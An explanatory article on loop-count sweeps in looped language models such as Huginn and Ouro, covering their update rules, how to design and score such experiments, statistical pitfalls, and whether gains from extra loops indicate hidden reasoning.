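# Varying the number of loop iterations as a behavioural experiment on looped models

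## Looped models and what changing the loop count does

A looped model is a neural network that applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times before producing an answer. Each pass through the block is called a loop. Most language models are instead standard transformers, which send their input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. Because the block in a looped model takes its own output as its next input, whoever runs the model can choose the number of passes, called the loop count. A loop sweep runs one trained model on the same questions at several loop counts. The accuracy curve plots the share of correct answers against the loop count.

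These experiments are of interest because a looped model's intermediate steps are hard to read. Many language models work through a hard question by writing a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps that a person can read. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a loop instead passes along a vector of thousands of numbers, and that the science of reading such vectors is still at an early stage. Changing the loop count yields a series of answers from a single model. Different internal procedures would often give different series, so the answers carry some information about the procedure, although they do not decode the vector.

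### The update rule

Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, provides a convenient notation. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, write its computation in three lines:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the input text. P consists of two ordinary layers that run once and turn the text into vectors e. The starting state s₀ is random noise. R is the shared block of four layers, which computes a new state from the old state and e. After r loops, the readout C, made of two more layers and the model's output head, turns the last state into probabilities for the next word. The model has eight distinct layers, but at 32 loops its input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

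The e inside R means that the block receives the question again in every loop, which is called input re-injection. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, proposed it under the name "recall" for networks that may loop thousands of times. They reasoned that features can lose or distort information as they pass through the loops, and that a network with a fresh copy of the problem can restore that information. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built their Ouro models without re-injection. In Ouro, the question enters once, as the first state, and each later loop receives only the previous loop's output.

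The trained loop count, r₀, is the number or range of loops used in training. It determines which states the block and the readout have had to handle. If training always ended after eight loops, the readout never had to turn the state after loop three into an answer, so a poor answer there may only mean that the readout does not fit that state. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) reports that looped models with a single fixed r₀ usually have this problem, and that their representations collapse at shorter and longer depths. Developers can avoid some of this problem through training. Geiping and colleagues drew a random loop count for every training sequence, mostly below a target average but occasionally far above it, and Zhu and colleagues applied the output head and a training loss after every loop.

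A fixed point is a state s* that another loop leaves unchanged, so s* = R(e, s*). Once a run reaches one, every further loop gives the same answer. An unchanging answer doesn't prove that the state is fixed, because the state can keep moving among positions that the readout turns into the same word. Looping also doesn't guarantee a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) raises this objection in *Less is More* to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network whose training method assumes that its states have settled. In the developers' example, the change per step shrank but stayed well above zero. Geiping and colleagues found that the states of many tokens (words or pieces of words) in Huginn settle, while others fall into orbits or drift steadily in one direction.

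### Five looped systems

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the transformer's stack with one shared step that revises the vectors for every position in a text and can run any number of times. The model also adds a code for the step number at each step, so the block's input indicates which loop it is on. With an optional halting mechanism, the average number of steps rose from 2.3 on questions that needed one supporting fact to 3.1 with two and 3.8 with three. The spread was wide (±2.2 for three facts), so this is a tendency across questions, not a rule of one step per fact.

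Deep thinking networks are convolutional networks trained on small puzzles and then tested on large ones with more loops. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reported that these networks generalised from easy to hard problems better than networks without loops. Bansal and colleagues added recall and a training method that starts from partly finished states.

Huginn-3.5B brought the design to general language modelling and was trained on 800 billion tokens of text. Ouro is a pair of language models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each Ouro model runs its whole stack of layers four times unless a learned gate stops it sooner.

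Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network and a state in two parts, a proposed answer y and a scratch vector z. In each round, the network updates z six times and then y once. Three rounds make up an improvement step, and the model runs for up to 16 of these steps. "One loop" could mean a single network call, a round of seven calls or an improvement step of 21 calls, so anyone who reports a loop sweep on this model has to specify which. The output head reads only y, so z affects the output only through y. Jolicoeur-Martineau shows that on Sudoku puzzles y decodes to a solution and z does not.

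### Three ways to change a run

The simplest manipulation is an early exit, which means running fewer loops than r₀ and applying the readout to the resulting state. Geiping and colleagues evaluated one Huginn checkpoint at several loop counts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 34.9% at one loop, 49.1% at four, 65.1% at eight, 69.5% at 16 and 69.9% at 32. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing until eight loops and then reached about 31% at 16. The same model therefore produced differently shaped curves on the two benchmarks. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* instead took each answer from the loop at which the network was most confident. That loop can vary between answers, so the overall score doesn't correspond to a single loop count and can't be plotted on a curve of accuracy against loop count.

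Running a model longer means using more than r₀ loops. Bansal and colleagues trained networks to compute running sums modulo two on 32-bit strings, using at most 30 loops, and then ran them for more loops on 512-bit strings. They also trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes, and these networks solved mazes as large as 201 × 201. Older designs got worse when run for this many loops, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking.

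The remaining manipulation changes the sequence itself, by skipping loops or changing the starting state. If every loop applies the same map, skipping the third of four passes gives the same state as stopping after three. Skipping is a separate experiment only when the loops differ, as in the Universal Transformer with its step numbers, or when the experimenter skips a pass for some words of the text but not others. Huginn already starts from noise, so one can easily change the starting state by drawing new noise and then check whether the answer stays the same. One can also start from a partly finished state, as Bansal and colleagues did in training. They ran a random number of loops, restarted from the result as if the run had just begun, and trained the network to make progress from there, partly to keep it from tracking how many loops it had run.

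In some designs, changing the loop count alters more than the length of the run. LoopFormer, the model of Ciccone and colleagues, gives each loop a position on a scale from 0 to 1 and a step size, and the step sizes must add up to 1. Four loops with steps of a quarter therefore differ from the first four loops of an eight-loop run, and a run can't be extended past its last loop because the steps already add up to 1. In per-layer looping, one of the arrangements in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), each layer runs r times before the next layer starts, so a four-loop run never passes through the final state of a two-loop run. Huginn and Ouro instead repeat their layers as a group, so a short run is the beginning of a long one, given the same input and starting state.

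### What shared weights make possible

These experiments count as behavioural because they use only the model's own readout. The experimenter sets the loop count or the starting state and records the model's answers, without using an extra classifier to interpret the hidden states or needing to know what any number in them represents.

Ordinary networks can stop early too, but they usually need added classifiers to do so. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six small classifiers to image-recognition networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the full computation, and trained them to predict the label from the features at that depth. In one version they froze the original network and trained only the classifiers; in the other they trained everything together from scratch. With VGG-16, a standard image network, on a 200-class task, the frozen version came close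 to 80% of the network's full accuracy at the third classifier, and the jointly trained version did so at the second. The best internal classifier scored 59.3% in the frozen version and 63.1% in the jointly trained one, against 58.6% for the original network. The curve of accuracy against depth therefore depends on how the experimenter set up the classifiers, which makes it weaker evidence about the network alone.

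For transformers, the "logit lens" applies the final output head to an intermediate layer without any extra training. It often gives sensible predictions, but the head was not trained on those layers' outputs. A looped model trained with one fixed loop count r₀ has the same weakness. Huginn and Ouro largely avoid it because their training included answers after different numbers of loops.

Weight sharing lets a model continue past its usual last step, which an early exit cannot do. An ordinary 28-layer network has no twenty-ninth layer to run, but the block in a looped model already takes its own output as input, so loop r₀ + 1 is well defined and needs no new parameters. The experiment tests whether that extra loop does anything useful.

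Several groups have tried to add loop iterations to ordinary pretrained models by repeating some of their layers. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. They set the loop count to three and tried every choice of first and last layer for the repeated block. Every setting scored below the unlooped model's 68.75%, and some scored close to chance. Blending the looped states with earlier ones raised the score to 69.53%, but this gain over the unlooped model was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.3 points.

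Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, saw plain repetition lower an average over 16 tasks by 17.71 points at six passes. They offer a plausible reason: the layers after the loop learned to receive the result of one pass and no other. Their remedy replaces K full steps with K partial ones,

x ← (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x),

where g is the repeated group of layers. The target is still roughly the endpoint of the original single pass, approached in smaller steps. A refined version gained up to 2.64 points on individual benchmarks, though partial steps through all 28 layers of a small Qwen3 model still cost 27.73 points on the 16-task average. A sweep over K in this scheme therefore varies how finely the model takes one step, which is a different question from what happens after more steps.

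Adding a loop to an existing model through further training helps less than one might expect. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Only the smallest looped model outperformed both the same model given identical training without a loop and the best unlooped use of the same computation. When a retrofitted model's accuracy falls as its loop count rises, the most likely cause is a mismatch between the repeated layers and the rest of the network, so the fall is weak evidence about any step-by-step procedure inside the model.

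### A worked example with pointers

Suppose a model with r₀ = 3 is given the pointers A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F and asked where three pointer steps from A lead. It gives the right answer, D, at three loops. At least three mechanisms would explain this.

The first block follows one pointer in every loop and never stops. Its state is the current letter n, and its rule is R(n) = next(n). The second block stops after following three pointers. Its state must include the number of steps left, so it is a pair (n, k) that starts at (A, 3). The block returns (next(n), k − 1) while k is above zero and leaves the pair unchanged once k reaches zero, so (D, 0) is a fixed point. The third block has memorised the answer to this question or computes it in a single loop, and because the input is re-injected, it produces D again in every loop. If the readout reports the current letter, the blocks give the following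 answers, with the correct ones in bold.

| Mechanism | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Loop 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a pointer in every loop | B | C | **D** | E | F |
| Follows three pointers, then stops | B | C | **D** | **D** | **D** |
| Looks the answer up in loop 1 | **D** | **D** | **D** | **D** | **D** |

At the trained loop count, the three are indistinguishable. Stopping after one or two loops distinguishes the lookup, which is already right while the two pointer-followers are still wrong. The pointer-followers give the same answers up to loop 3 and differ only when a fourth loop is run, where the endless follower moves on to E and the other stays at D. Over many such questions, accuracy plotted against loop count would spike at loop 3 for the endless follower, step up at loop 3 for the one that stops, and stay flat for the lookup.

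The letters that the model outputs at each loop count give more information than the accuracy curve. Imagine a fourth block that finds D at once but takes until loop 3 to move it into the part of the state that the readout uses. Its accuracy curve would show the same step up at loop 3, but we would not expect it to output B and then C first. An experimenter who recorded only whether each answer was right would lose the evidence that distinguishes this block from one that reaches D through B and C.

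The choice of pointers also matters, because if D pointed to itself, the endless follower would stay at D too, and extra loops would not distinguish it from a model that stops there. If the loop count can't be changed, changing the question can help. With three loops and a two-step question, the endless follower still answers D, but the correct answer is C.

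## Setting up a loop sweep: models, tasks and scoring

In the pointer example, the model could do the task, the experimenter knew how many steps each question needed, and right answers were easy to tell from wrong ones. In a real loop sweep, the experimenter has to prepare for each of these, and a mistake in any of them can produce a curve that looks like a finding.

### One checkpoint or several models

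A loop sweep runs a single checkpoint, or saved set of trained weights, at several loop counts. Some published results look similar but come from training a separate model for each loop count. For *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four 7-billion-parameter coding models with one, two, three and four loops, and ran each at the loop count it was trained with. The models scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4% respectively on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

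The three-loop model did worse than the two-loop model, but the two have different weights, so the comparison doesn't show that running a third loop makes a given model worse. Stopping the three-loop model after two loops would not turn it into the two-loop model. The design also differs from plain looping. From the second loop on, each token receives the previous loop's state of the token before it, which lets the loops run in parallel. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to this shift. Their results can help a developer decide how many loops to train with in this design.

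Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, also compared separately trained models. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops and kept the total at 20 layer applications by shrinking the shared block from eight layers to four to two as the loops increased. They then fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on an effective number of parameters,

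N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters that run once and N_rec those in the shared block. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers, and if φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. They estimated 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times counts for about 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks. This doesn't tell us whether one of their four-loop models would improve with a fifth loop or suffer from losing its fourth.

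With a single checkpoint, the experimenter changes only the number of loop iterations, r, and keeps the weights, prompts, questions and numerical precision the same. For Huginn, the starting noise for each question should also stay the same.

A sweep with widely spaced loop counts can miss the peak in accuracy. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro-2.6B on logic problems at ten loop counts from 1 to 32. Accuracy was 53.0% at one loop, 64.2% at four (the trained count), 59.8% at eight and 58.3% at 32. Testing only 1, 8 and 32 loops would have shown a small rise and then almost no change. Running every loop count up to about twice r₀, with wider gaps after that, avoids this problem with little extra compute.

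### Tasks with a known number of steps

Ordinary benchmarks don't specify how many steps each question needs, so Viakhirev and colleagues generated three families of artificial tasks. In each family, one setting fixes the exact number of steps, d*, and another, the width w, varies separately.

In the circuit family, the model must compute the output of a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates such as AND and OR. The depth is the number of gates in a row between input and output, so "(A and B) or (C and D)" has depth two. In the hops family, the model gets a map of pointers, as in the earlier example, and must find where d* pointer steps lead. In the parity family, it must determine whether a chosen subset of answers contains an odd or an even number of ones. Every answer in all three families is a single token, so the experimenter can read it from the model's top choice without interpreting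 longer text.

The task families differ in how much a partial computation improves accuracy. On parity, a model that has all but one of the relevant bits still has to guess. In a circuit, one true input to an OR gate settles the gate's output, so a model can beat chance without evaluating every gate. Moderate accuracy on circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model evaluates the whole circuit.

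Pointer questions make it easy to vary the number of steps while keeping the input the same size. The same map of eight pointers can be used for questions of one to four steps by changing only the number in the question. Prompt length is harder to control with circuits, because a deeper circuit of the same width usually has more gates. Padding the shallow circuits with gates that don't affect the output would keep the prompts equally long.

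Longer inputs would also raise the number of steps, but they test several abilities at once. When Bansal and colleagues moved from 32-bit to 512-bit strings, their networks had to take more steps and also handle positions far beyond any in the training data. A failure could come from either the extra steps or the unfamiliar positions. Training can also create a spurious correlation between input length and loop count. Viakhirev and colleagues cite Kuo and colleagues, who attribute some of the variation in results past the trained loop count to this correlation.

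If the model takes a roughly constant number of steps per loop, questions with a larger d* should become correct at later loops. We can't predict the exact loop from d* alone, because one loop of Ouro-1.4B contains 24 layers, which might be enough to follow several pointers. A correct three-step answer after loop 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

One reason to plot each depth separately is that averaging across depths can make abrupt improvement look gradual. Suppose a model follows one pointer per loop and stops when it reaches the answer, and the test set contains equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-step questions. Overall accuracy is 25% after one loop, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four, although each question goes from wrong to right in a single loop.

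The model must also have learned the task at the depths being tested. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models on one-step pointer questions and then tested them on questions with two, three and four steps. The models scored between 0.1% and 3.0%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and running more loops did not help. Models trained on a mixture of eight combinations of depth and width learned none of them in the number of training steps that had been enough for the single combination.

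Generated tasks can also contain errors. An early version of the parity generator gave every question the same answer at small widths, so a model could have scored perfectly on those questions without computing parity. The group now checks each question with a separately written program and, for yes-or-no tasks, balances the two answers exactly at every depth and width.

### Written reasoning and the cache

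A model that is allowed to write before it answers can do more computation either by running more loops per token or by producing more tokens, and producing more tokens can matter far more. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) found that Ouro-1.4B at four loops solved 23% of 200 GSM8K problems (school-level arithmetic word problems) when it had to answer immediately. The paper cites 75–77% for the same model with written reasoning at two to four loops. If the model is allowed to write during a sweep, a low score at one loop could mean that the answer needed more loops, or that the model wrote a worse chain of thought and followed it to a wrong answer.

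The simplest control is a prompt that leads the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Shalev Merin opened each prompt with four example problems, each followed directly by its final answer, and ended it with the test question and the word "Answer:". The experimenter should still check that the output begins with an answer at every loop count, because a model run with too few loops may not follow the pattern.

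When the written text is of interest, one can hold it fixed. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Ouro write solutions at its full four loops, then fed the same text back in at lower loop counts and recorded how often the model's next-word prediction stayed the same. This procedure, called teacher forcing, prevents one changed word from altering everything after it. However, it measures agreement with the four-loop run, which can be wrong. At one loop, the released Ouro-2.6B agreed with its four-loop predictions at 94.9% of positions, but it solved only 72.9% of the problems at four loops.

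Removing loops can also affect what the model stores about earlier tokens. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, a language model caches vectors from earlier tokens and uses them in attention. Ouro caches separate vectors for each loop, so a new token in its second loop attends to the vectors from earlier tokens' second loops. If every token stops after two loops, the cache has no vectors for loops three and four.

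The missing entries don't affect a plain early exit in such a model, because a token that stops after two loops never attends to entries from later loops. Its output is the same whether the earlier tokens ran two loops or four. The missing entries matter when tokens run different numbers of loops, or when a token skips the early loops and attends to the later entries. Other designs arrange the cache differently. In LoopCoder-v2, every later loop attends to the entries from loop one.

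Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B so that a new token could skip the early loops and start at a later one. With two loops per token, the model scored 74.9% on GSM8K when the cache was two loops deep and 85.3% when it was four loops deep. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 58.8% and 70.8%. The tokens ran loops one and two in the first condition and loops three and four in the second, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the cache. But both conditions fit the description "two loops per token", and their scores differ by more than ten points. A report of a sweep should therefore state how many loops the prompt and the earlier output tokens ran, and which cache entries the answer token could attend to.

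### Floors, a competence threshold and an identity check

The floor is the accuracy a model could reach without solving the task. Viakhirev and colleagues set it at the accuracy of random guessing among the allowed answers or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. For a balanced yes-or-no task, both are 50%. For pointer questions with 26 possible letters, random guessing gives 3.8%, but in one of their test sets the most common letter was correct 7.2% of the time, so that was the floor.

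They also decided in advance to analyse a model on a task only if its best accuracy over the loop counts reached 30% and exceeded the floor by more than five points. The second condition is stricter on a balanced yes-or-no task, where it requires more than 55%, while the first is stricter on the pointer task. With four worked examples in the prompt, Ouro-2.6B passed on circuits with 64.2% but failed on pointers with 16.6%, which is well above the floor but below 30%.

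The exact numbers are a judgement call, but the margin should depend on the number of test questions. With 800 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.8 points, so a five-point margin allows for some luck in picking the best of ten loop counts. With 100 questions, the standard error is five points, so the same margin would be too small.

Huginn's results on the circuit task, without worked examples, show why the threshold is needed. Accuracy was 0.4% at one loop, zero at four, 31.1% at eight and 44.8% at 32, and it stayed near 45% up to 256 loops. Always answering "1" would have scored 50%. Accuracy near zero on such a task means that the model's top choice was usually not an allowed answer, so the rise probably reflects Huginn getting better at answering in the right format with more loops. Without the threshold, the rise could be mistaken for an ability to solve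 logic problems given enough loops.

An identity check compares two runs that must give the same result if the code is correct. Viakhirev and colleagues removed a normalisation step that Ouro applies between loops. A single loop never uses this step, so the altered and unaltered models should agree exactly at r = 1. Their results matched to four decimal places.

A plain sweep involves no such alteration, but other comparisons can do the same job. At r₀, the sweep code should reproduce the output of the developers' own code. Shalev Merin made this comparison for Ouro and found no difference in the output scores on the check prompts. Extending a run should also leave its earlier states unchanged. In *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the first four states of Ouro-2.6B stayed the same when they computed a fifth. Without such checks, small differences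 in set-up can be mistaken for real effects. For example, two of their Huginn runs on the same 1,319 questions, with different starting noise and execution settings, gave 107 and 102 cases of one type of harmful loop.

### Scores that mislead

The scoring program needs to be checked as carefully as the model. One of Shalev Merin's early scorers accepted an answer only if a line break followed it. It gave Huginn 0% because Huginn's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, merges line breaks with other characters. Without that requirement, Huginn scored 5.5%, in line with a published result of 4.9%. Viakhirev and colleagues at first looked for the wrong token in Huginn's answers, because its tokeniser joins a space and the digit after it into one token, while Ouro's keeps them separate. They caught the mistake by tracking how often the model's top choice was an allowed answer. Huginn still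 failed to meet their threshold after the correction, so the bug had not caused that failure.

A constant answer is harder to notice, because it can score well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Guo and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B answered Yes to 3,268 of 3,270 questions at loops 3 and 4, and to all of them at loop 12. Accuracy at those loop counts is essentially the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. A flat stretch in the accuracy curve would then look like a stable solution, and a drop from an earlier loop could reflect a growing bias towards one word. Guo and colleagues also found that the model's support for the correct answers fell between loops 1 and 3, but they caution against reading this as a decline in reasoning. Plotting the share of the most common answer beside accuracy makes the problem easy to see.

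Accuracy and average confidence can also move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues compared Ouro-1.4B at loops 4 and 5 on 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The average log-probability of the correct option fell by 0.008 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.011), while accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.2%. The fall is statistically clear, but the rise is a net gain of eight questions and could be noise.

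Accuracy can rise while the mean log-probability of the correct option falls. Suppose a model answers three questions with two options each, and gives the correct options probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.49. It gets two right, and the mean log-probability is −0.31. After another loop, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.51. The model gets all three right, but the mean log-probability drops to −0.37. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option is ahead, while the log-probability also reflects the size of its lead. The experimenter should choose one as the main measure before running the sweep, and report the other as well.

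### Paired tests and training seeds

A loop sweep uses the same questions at every loop count, so the analysis should compare results question by question. McNemar's test does this for two loop counts. It counts only the questions whose result changes between them and checks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

Suppose accuracy on 800 questions falls from 60% at four loops to 57% at eight, a net loss of 24 correct answers. If 40 questions went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If 212 went from right to wrong and 188 from wrong to right, the same net loss gives a p-value of about 0.25. A test that treated the two runs as separate samples would give about 0.22 in both cases and miss the clear effect in the first case.

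To get an interval for a difference in average score, one can instead draw whole questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's results at all loop counts together, and recompute the difference each time. Guo and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each interval. Such intervals can be wide. Using 200 problems, Shalev Merin estimated that Ouro gained 3 points between loops 2 and 4, with an interval from −1.5 to +7.5. A sweep also allows comparisons between many pairs of loop counts, and some differences will look significant by chance. Viakhirev and colleagues apply the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

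These tests support conclusions about one checkpoint. Claims that a training method produces a certain curve have to be tested across training runs, because training the same design again from a different random seed can give a different result. Each run then counts as one observation, however many questions the model is tested on. Viakhirev and colleagues trained 16 small models per design for their main comparison and tested the differences between runs. They point out that averaging over questions would treat one run as a thousand observations.

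With only a few seeds per design, only large differences can be detected. One comparison with six runs per design uses Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random run of one design beats a random run of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. At that sample size, the test used is significant at the 5% level only if the absolute value of δ is at least 0.72, which means the two groups must be almost completely separated.

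### Equal loop counts and unequal overshoot

Comparing two looped models at the same number of loops can also mislead if their trained loop counts differ. Suppose model A was trained with r₀ = 4 loops and model B with r₀ = 8. At 16 loops, A runs at four times its trained count and B at only twice, so if B does better, it may simply be because it is closer to its training conditions. Viakhirev and colleagues call the ratio r/r₀ the overshoot and recommend comparing models at equal overshoot, such as A at 8 loops with B at 16, or A at 16 with B at 32.

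They demonstrate the problem with three designs that each apply 24 layers at their trained loop count. The first runs a six-layer block four times, the second runs a twelve-layer block twice, and the third is an ordinary 24-layer stack trained with a single pass. The accuracies below are averages over six training runs on the circuit task.

| Block | r₀ | r/r₀ at 32 loops | Accuracy at 32 loops | Loops at r/r₀ = 8 | Accuracy at r/r₀ = 8 |
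|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 4 | 8 | 90.7% | 32 | 90.7% |
| 12 layers | 2 | 16 | 83.8% | 16 | 91.8% |
| 24 layers | 1 | 32 | 49.0% | 8 | 82.8% |

At equal overshoot, robustness does not increase with the number of loops used in training, although it seems to increase sharply when every model is run for 32 loops. None of the remaining differences at equal overshoot is statistically detectable, but with six runs per design, a moderate real difference could have gone undetected. On the pointer task, the four-loop design still led at eight times the trained loop count, scoring 95.7% against 73.3% and 73.7% for the others. Its advantage over the 24-layer stack had a p-value of 0.026, which would not remain significant after correction for the eight comparisons.

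Matching the overshoot in this experiment also matched the amount of computation. At 32 loops, the three designs run 192, 384 and 768 layers, whereas at eight times the trained count each runs 192. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the difference in overshoot or the difference in computation produced the misleading order. Matching overshoot doesn't always match computation. If models A and B both had six-layer blocks but B was trained with twice as many loops, running A for 16 loops and B for 32 would give equal overshoot, but B would run twice as many layers.

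The ratio is a sensible convention, but there is no theoretical basis for treating it as the right measure of distance from training. A at 16 loops and B at 32 have the same ratio, but A is 12 loops past its training count and B is 24 past. Huginn trained with random loop counts, so it has no single r₀, and the experimenter has to describe the range and say which value goes into the ratio. If a comparison's result depends on whether the axis shows the ratio or the number of extra loops, it should be plotted both ways.

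### A short protocol

1. Choose one checkpoint. Record its trained loop count or range, and define what counts as one loop.
2. Generate equal numbers of questions at each depth, keep the input size constant, and check the answers with a separately written program.
3. Use a prompt that calls for an immediate answer. State how many loops the earlier tokens run and which cache entries the answer token can consult.
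4. Before running the sweep, write down the loop counts, the floor, the competence threshold, the main measure and the comparisons to test.
5. Run the model at r₀ and compare the output with that of the developers' code. Then check that a longer run leaves the earlier states unchanged.
6. Run every question at every loop count from the same starting state. Save the answer itself and the score of each option, as well as whether the answer was right.
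7. Plot accuracy for each depth together with the floor, the share of allowed answers and the share of the most common answer.
8. Test differences on paired questions and correct for the number of tests. When comparing ways of training, count each training run once and compare models at equal r/r₀.

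## Deciding what a gain from extra loops shows

If accuracy rises with the loop count in a well-run sweep, the extra loops helped. Researchers disagree about whether they helped by carrying out more steps of reasoning. Some see the rise as a sign of a hidden chain of thought, in which the model works out intermediate results in its state and uses them in later loops. But extra loops could also improve answers without producing intermediate results.

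### The case for hidden reasoning

Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn needs different numbers of loops for different tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions that they describe as straightforward recall, it scored 80.0% at four loops and 92.1% at eight, then barely improved. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, needed many more loops. The model was not given labels for task difficulty, so this ordering emerged from ordinary training on text.

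Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn without a loop, with the same number of parameters and on the same first 180 billion tokens. This version solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems when writing out its reasoning, while Huginn solved 9.0% at the same point in training. By 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8% with 32 loops but still none with one loop. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the later progress on hard tasks comes entirely from using the block repeatedly.

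Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, asked how much of a deep model's advantage a small model can recover by looping. They compared an ordinary 24-layer model of about one billion parameters with a smaller model that has k layers, and with the same k layers looped until the total reached 24. Their measure is

share of gap closed = (looped − small) / (deep − small),

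where each term is an average accuracy. With four layers looped six times, looping closed 52% of the gap on closed-book questions, which mostly test memorised facts. It closed 61% on questions that come with a source text, 77% on maths word problems and 133% on a set of simple artificial reasoning tests, where the looped model beat the deep one.

Saunshi and colleagues also report that accuracy grows with the logarithm of effective depth (the number of layers the input passes through, counting repeats), so each doubling of depth adds the same number of points. They say the relative benefit is larger for tasks that need more reasoning, and they prove that a looped model can in principle simulate T steps of a written chain of thought in T loops.

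Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and found that looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits of information per parameter. When models had to solve nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps, looped models did better than unlooped models with the same number of parameters. If looping doesn't help a model store more facts, its benefits on other tasks probably come from better use of what the model knows.

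These results make hidden reasoning plausible, but each has a weakness. Huginn's score on SciQ, a recall task, rises from 47.1% at one loop to 93.5% at 32, a gain of 46 points compared with 35 on GSM8K. Huginn's lead over its unlooped twin was 11.5 points on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, and 7.2 on GSM8K. The GSM8K lead looks much larger as a ratio because the twin scored close to zero.

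The pattern in Saunshi and colleagues' results also depends on which layers the model loops. Looping only the middle layers of a 12-layer model closed 94% of the gap on closed-book questions and 62% on maths word problems, so memorised facts benefited more than maths. Huginn also loops only its middle layers. Saunshi and colleagues compared separately trained models, not one checkpoint run at several loop counts. The proof about simulating a chain of thought shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

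### Other explanations for a rising curve

Alternatively, the first exit may be poorly trained, and much of the gain at loop 2 may only make up for that. Ouro's training loss includes every loop but weights each one by the probability that the learned gate stops there, so some exits may have received less training than others.

Extra loops could also improve the format of the answers. Geiping and colleagues scored the same Huginn run on GSM8K in two ways. A strict scorer, which accepts only answers in the prescribed form, gave 24.9%, and a more flexible one gave 38.1%. If extra loops made the model follow the prescribed form more often without improving its arithmetic, the strict score could still rise by up to 13 points.

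A third possibility is general refinement, where each loop makes the model's predictions somewhat better on nearly everything, much as additional layers do in an ordinary model. We would then expect gains on recall, grammar and arithmetic alike. Refinement and hidden reasoning can occur together, so we need to test whether a task that requires several steps gains more than refinement alone would give it.

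### The GSM8K curves

GSM8K is a natural benchmark for testing for hidden reasoning because its problems require several arithmetic steps. Three published sweeps of the loop count used it under different conditions.

| Model and condition | Problems | Loop counts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, writes out its reasoning | 1,319 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 26.7, 38.2, 39.1, 39.7 |
| Huginn, answers directly | 1,319 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 3.11, 4.47, 4.78, 4.93, 4.70, 4.93, 4.62 |
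| Ouro-1.4B, answers directly | 200 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6.5, 20.0, 22.5, 23.0 |

The first row comes from Jin and colleagues, who ran one checkpoint at all four loop counts. The checkpoint appears to be a version of Huginn that they had fine-tuned on instructions, not the released model. Going from 8 to 16 loops adds 11.5 points, and the next two doublings add 0.9 and 0.6, so this curve doesn't follow the logarithmic rule that Saunshi and colleagues found across separately trained models.

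The second row is from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who instructed Huginn to return only the final answer and showed it eight examples of doing so. Accuracy rose from 3.11% (41 correct answers) at four loops to 4.93% (65) at 32. From eight loops to 256, the number correct stayed between 59 and 65, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The strict and flexible scores were identical at every loop count, so the choice of scoring rule doesn't affect this curve. Lu and colleagues list 24.87% (strict) and 38.13% (flexible) for Huginn with written reasoning. They label that run as 64 loops, although Geiping and colleagues published the same two figures for 32.

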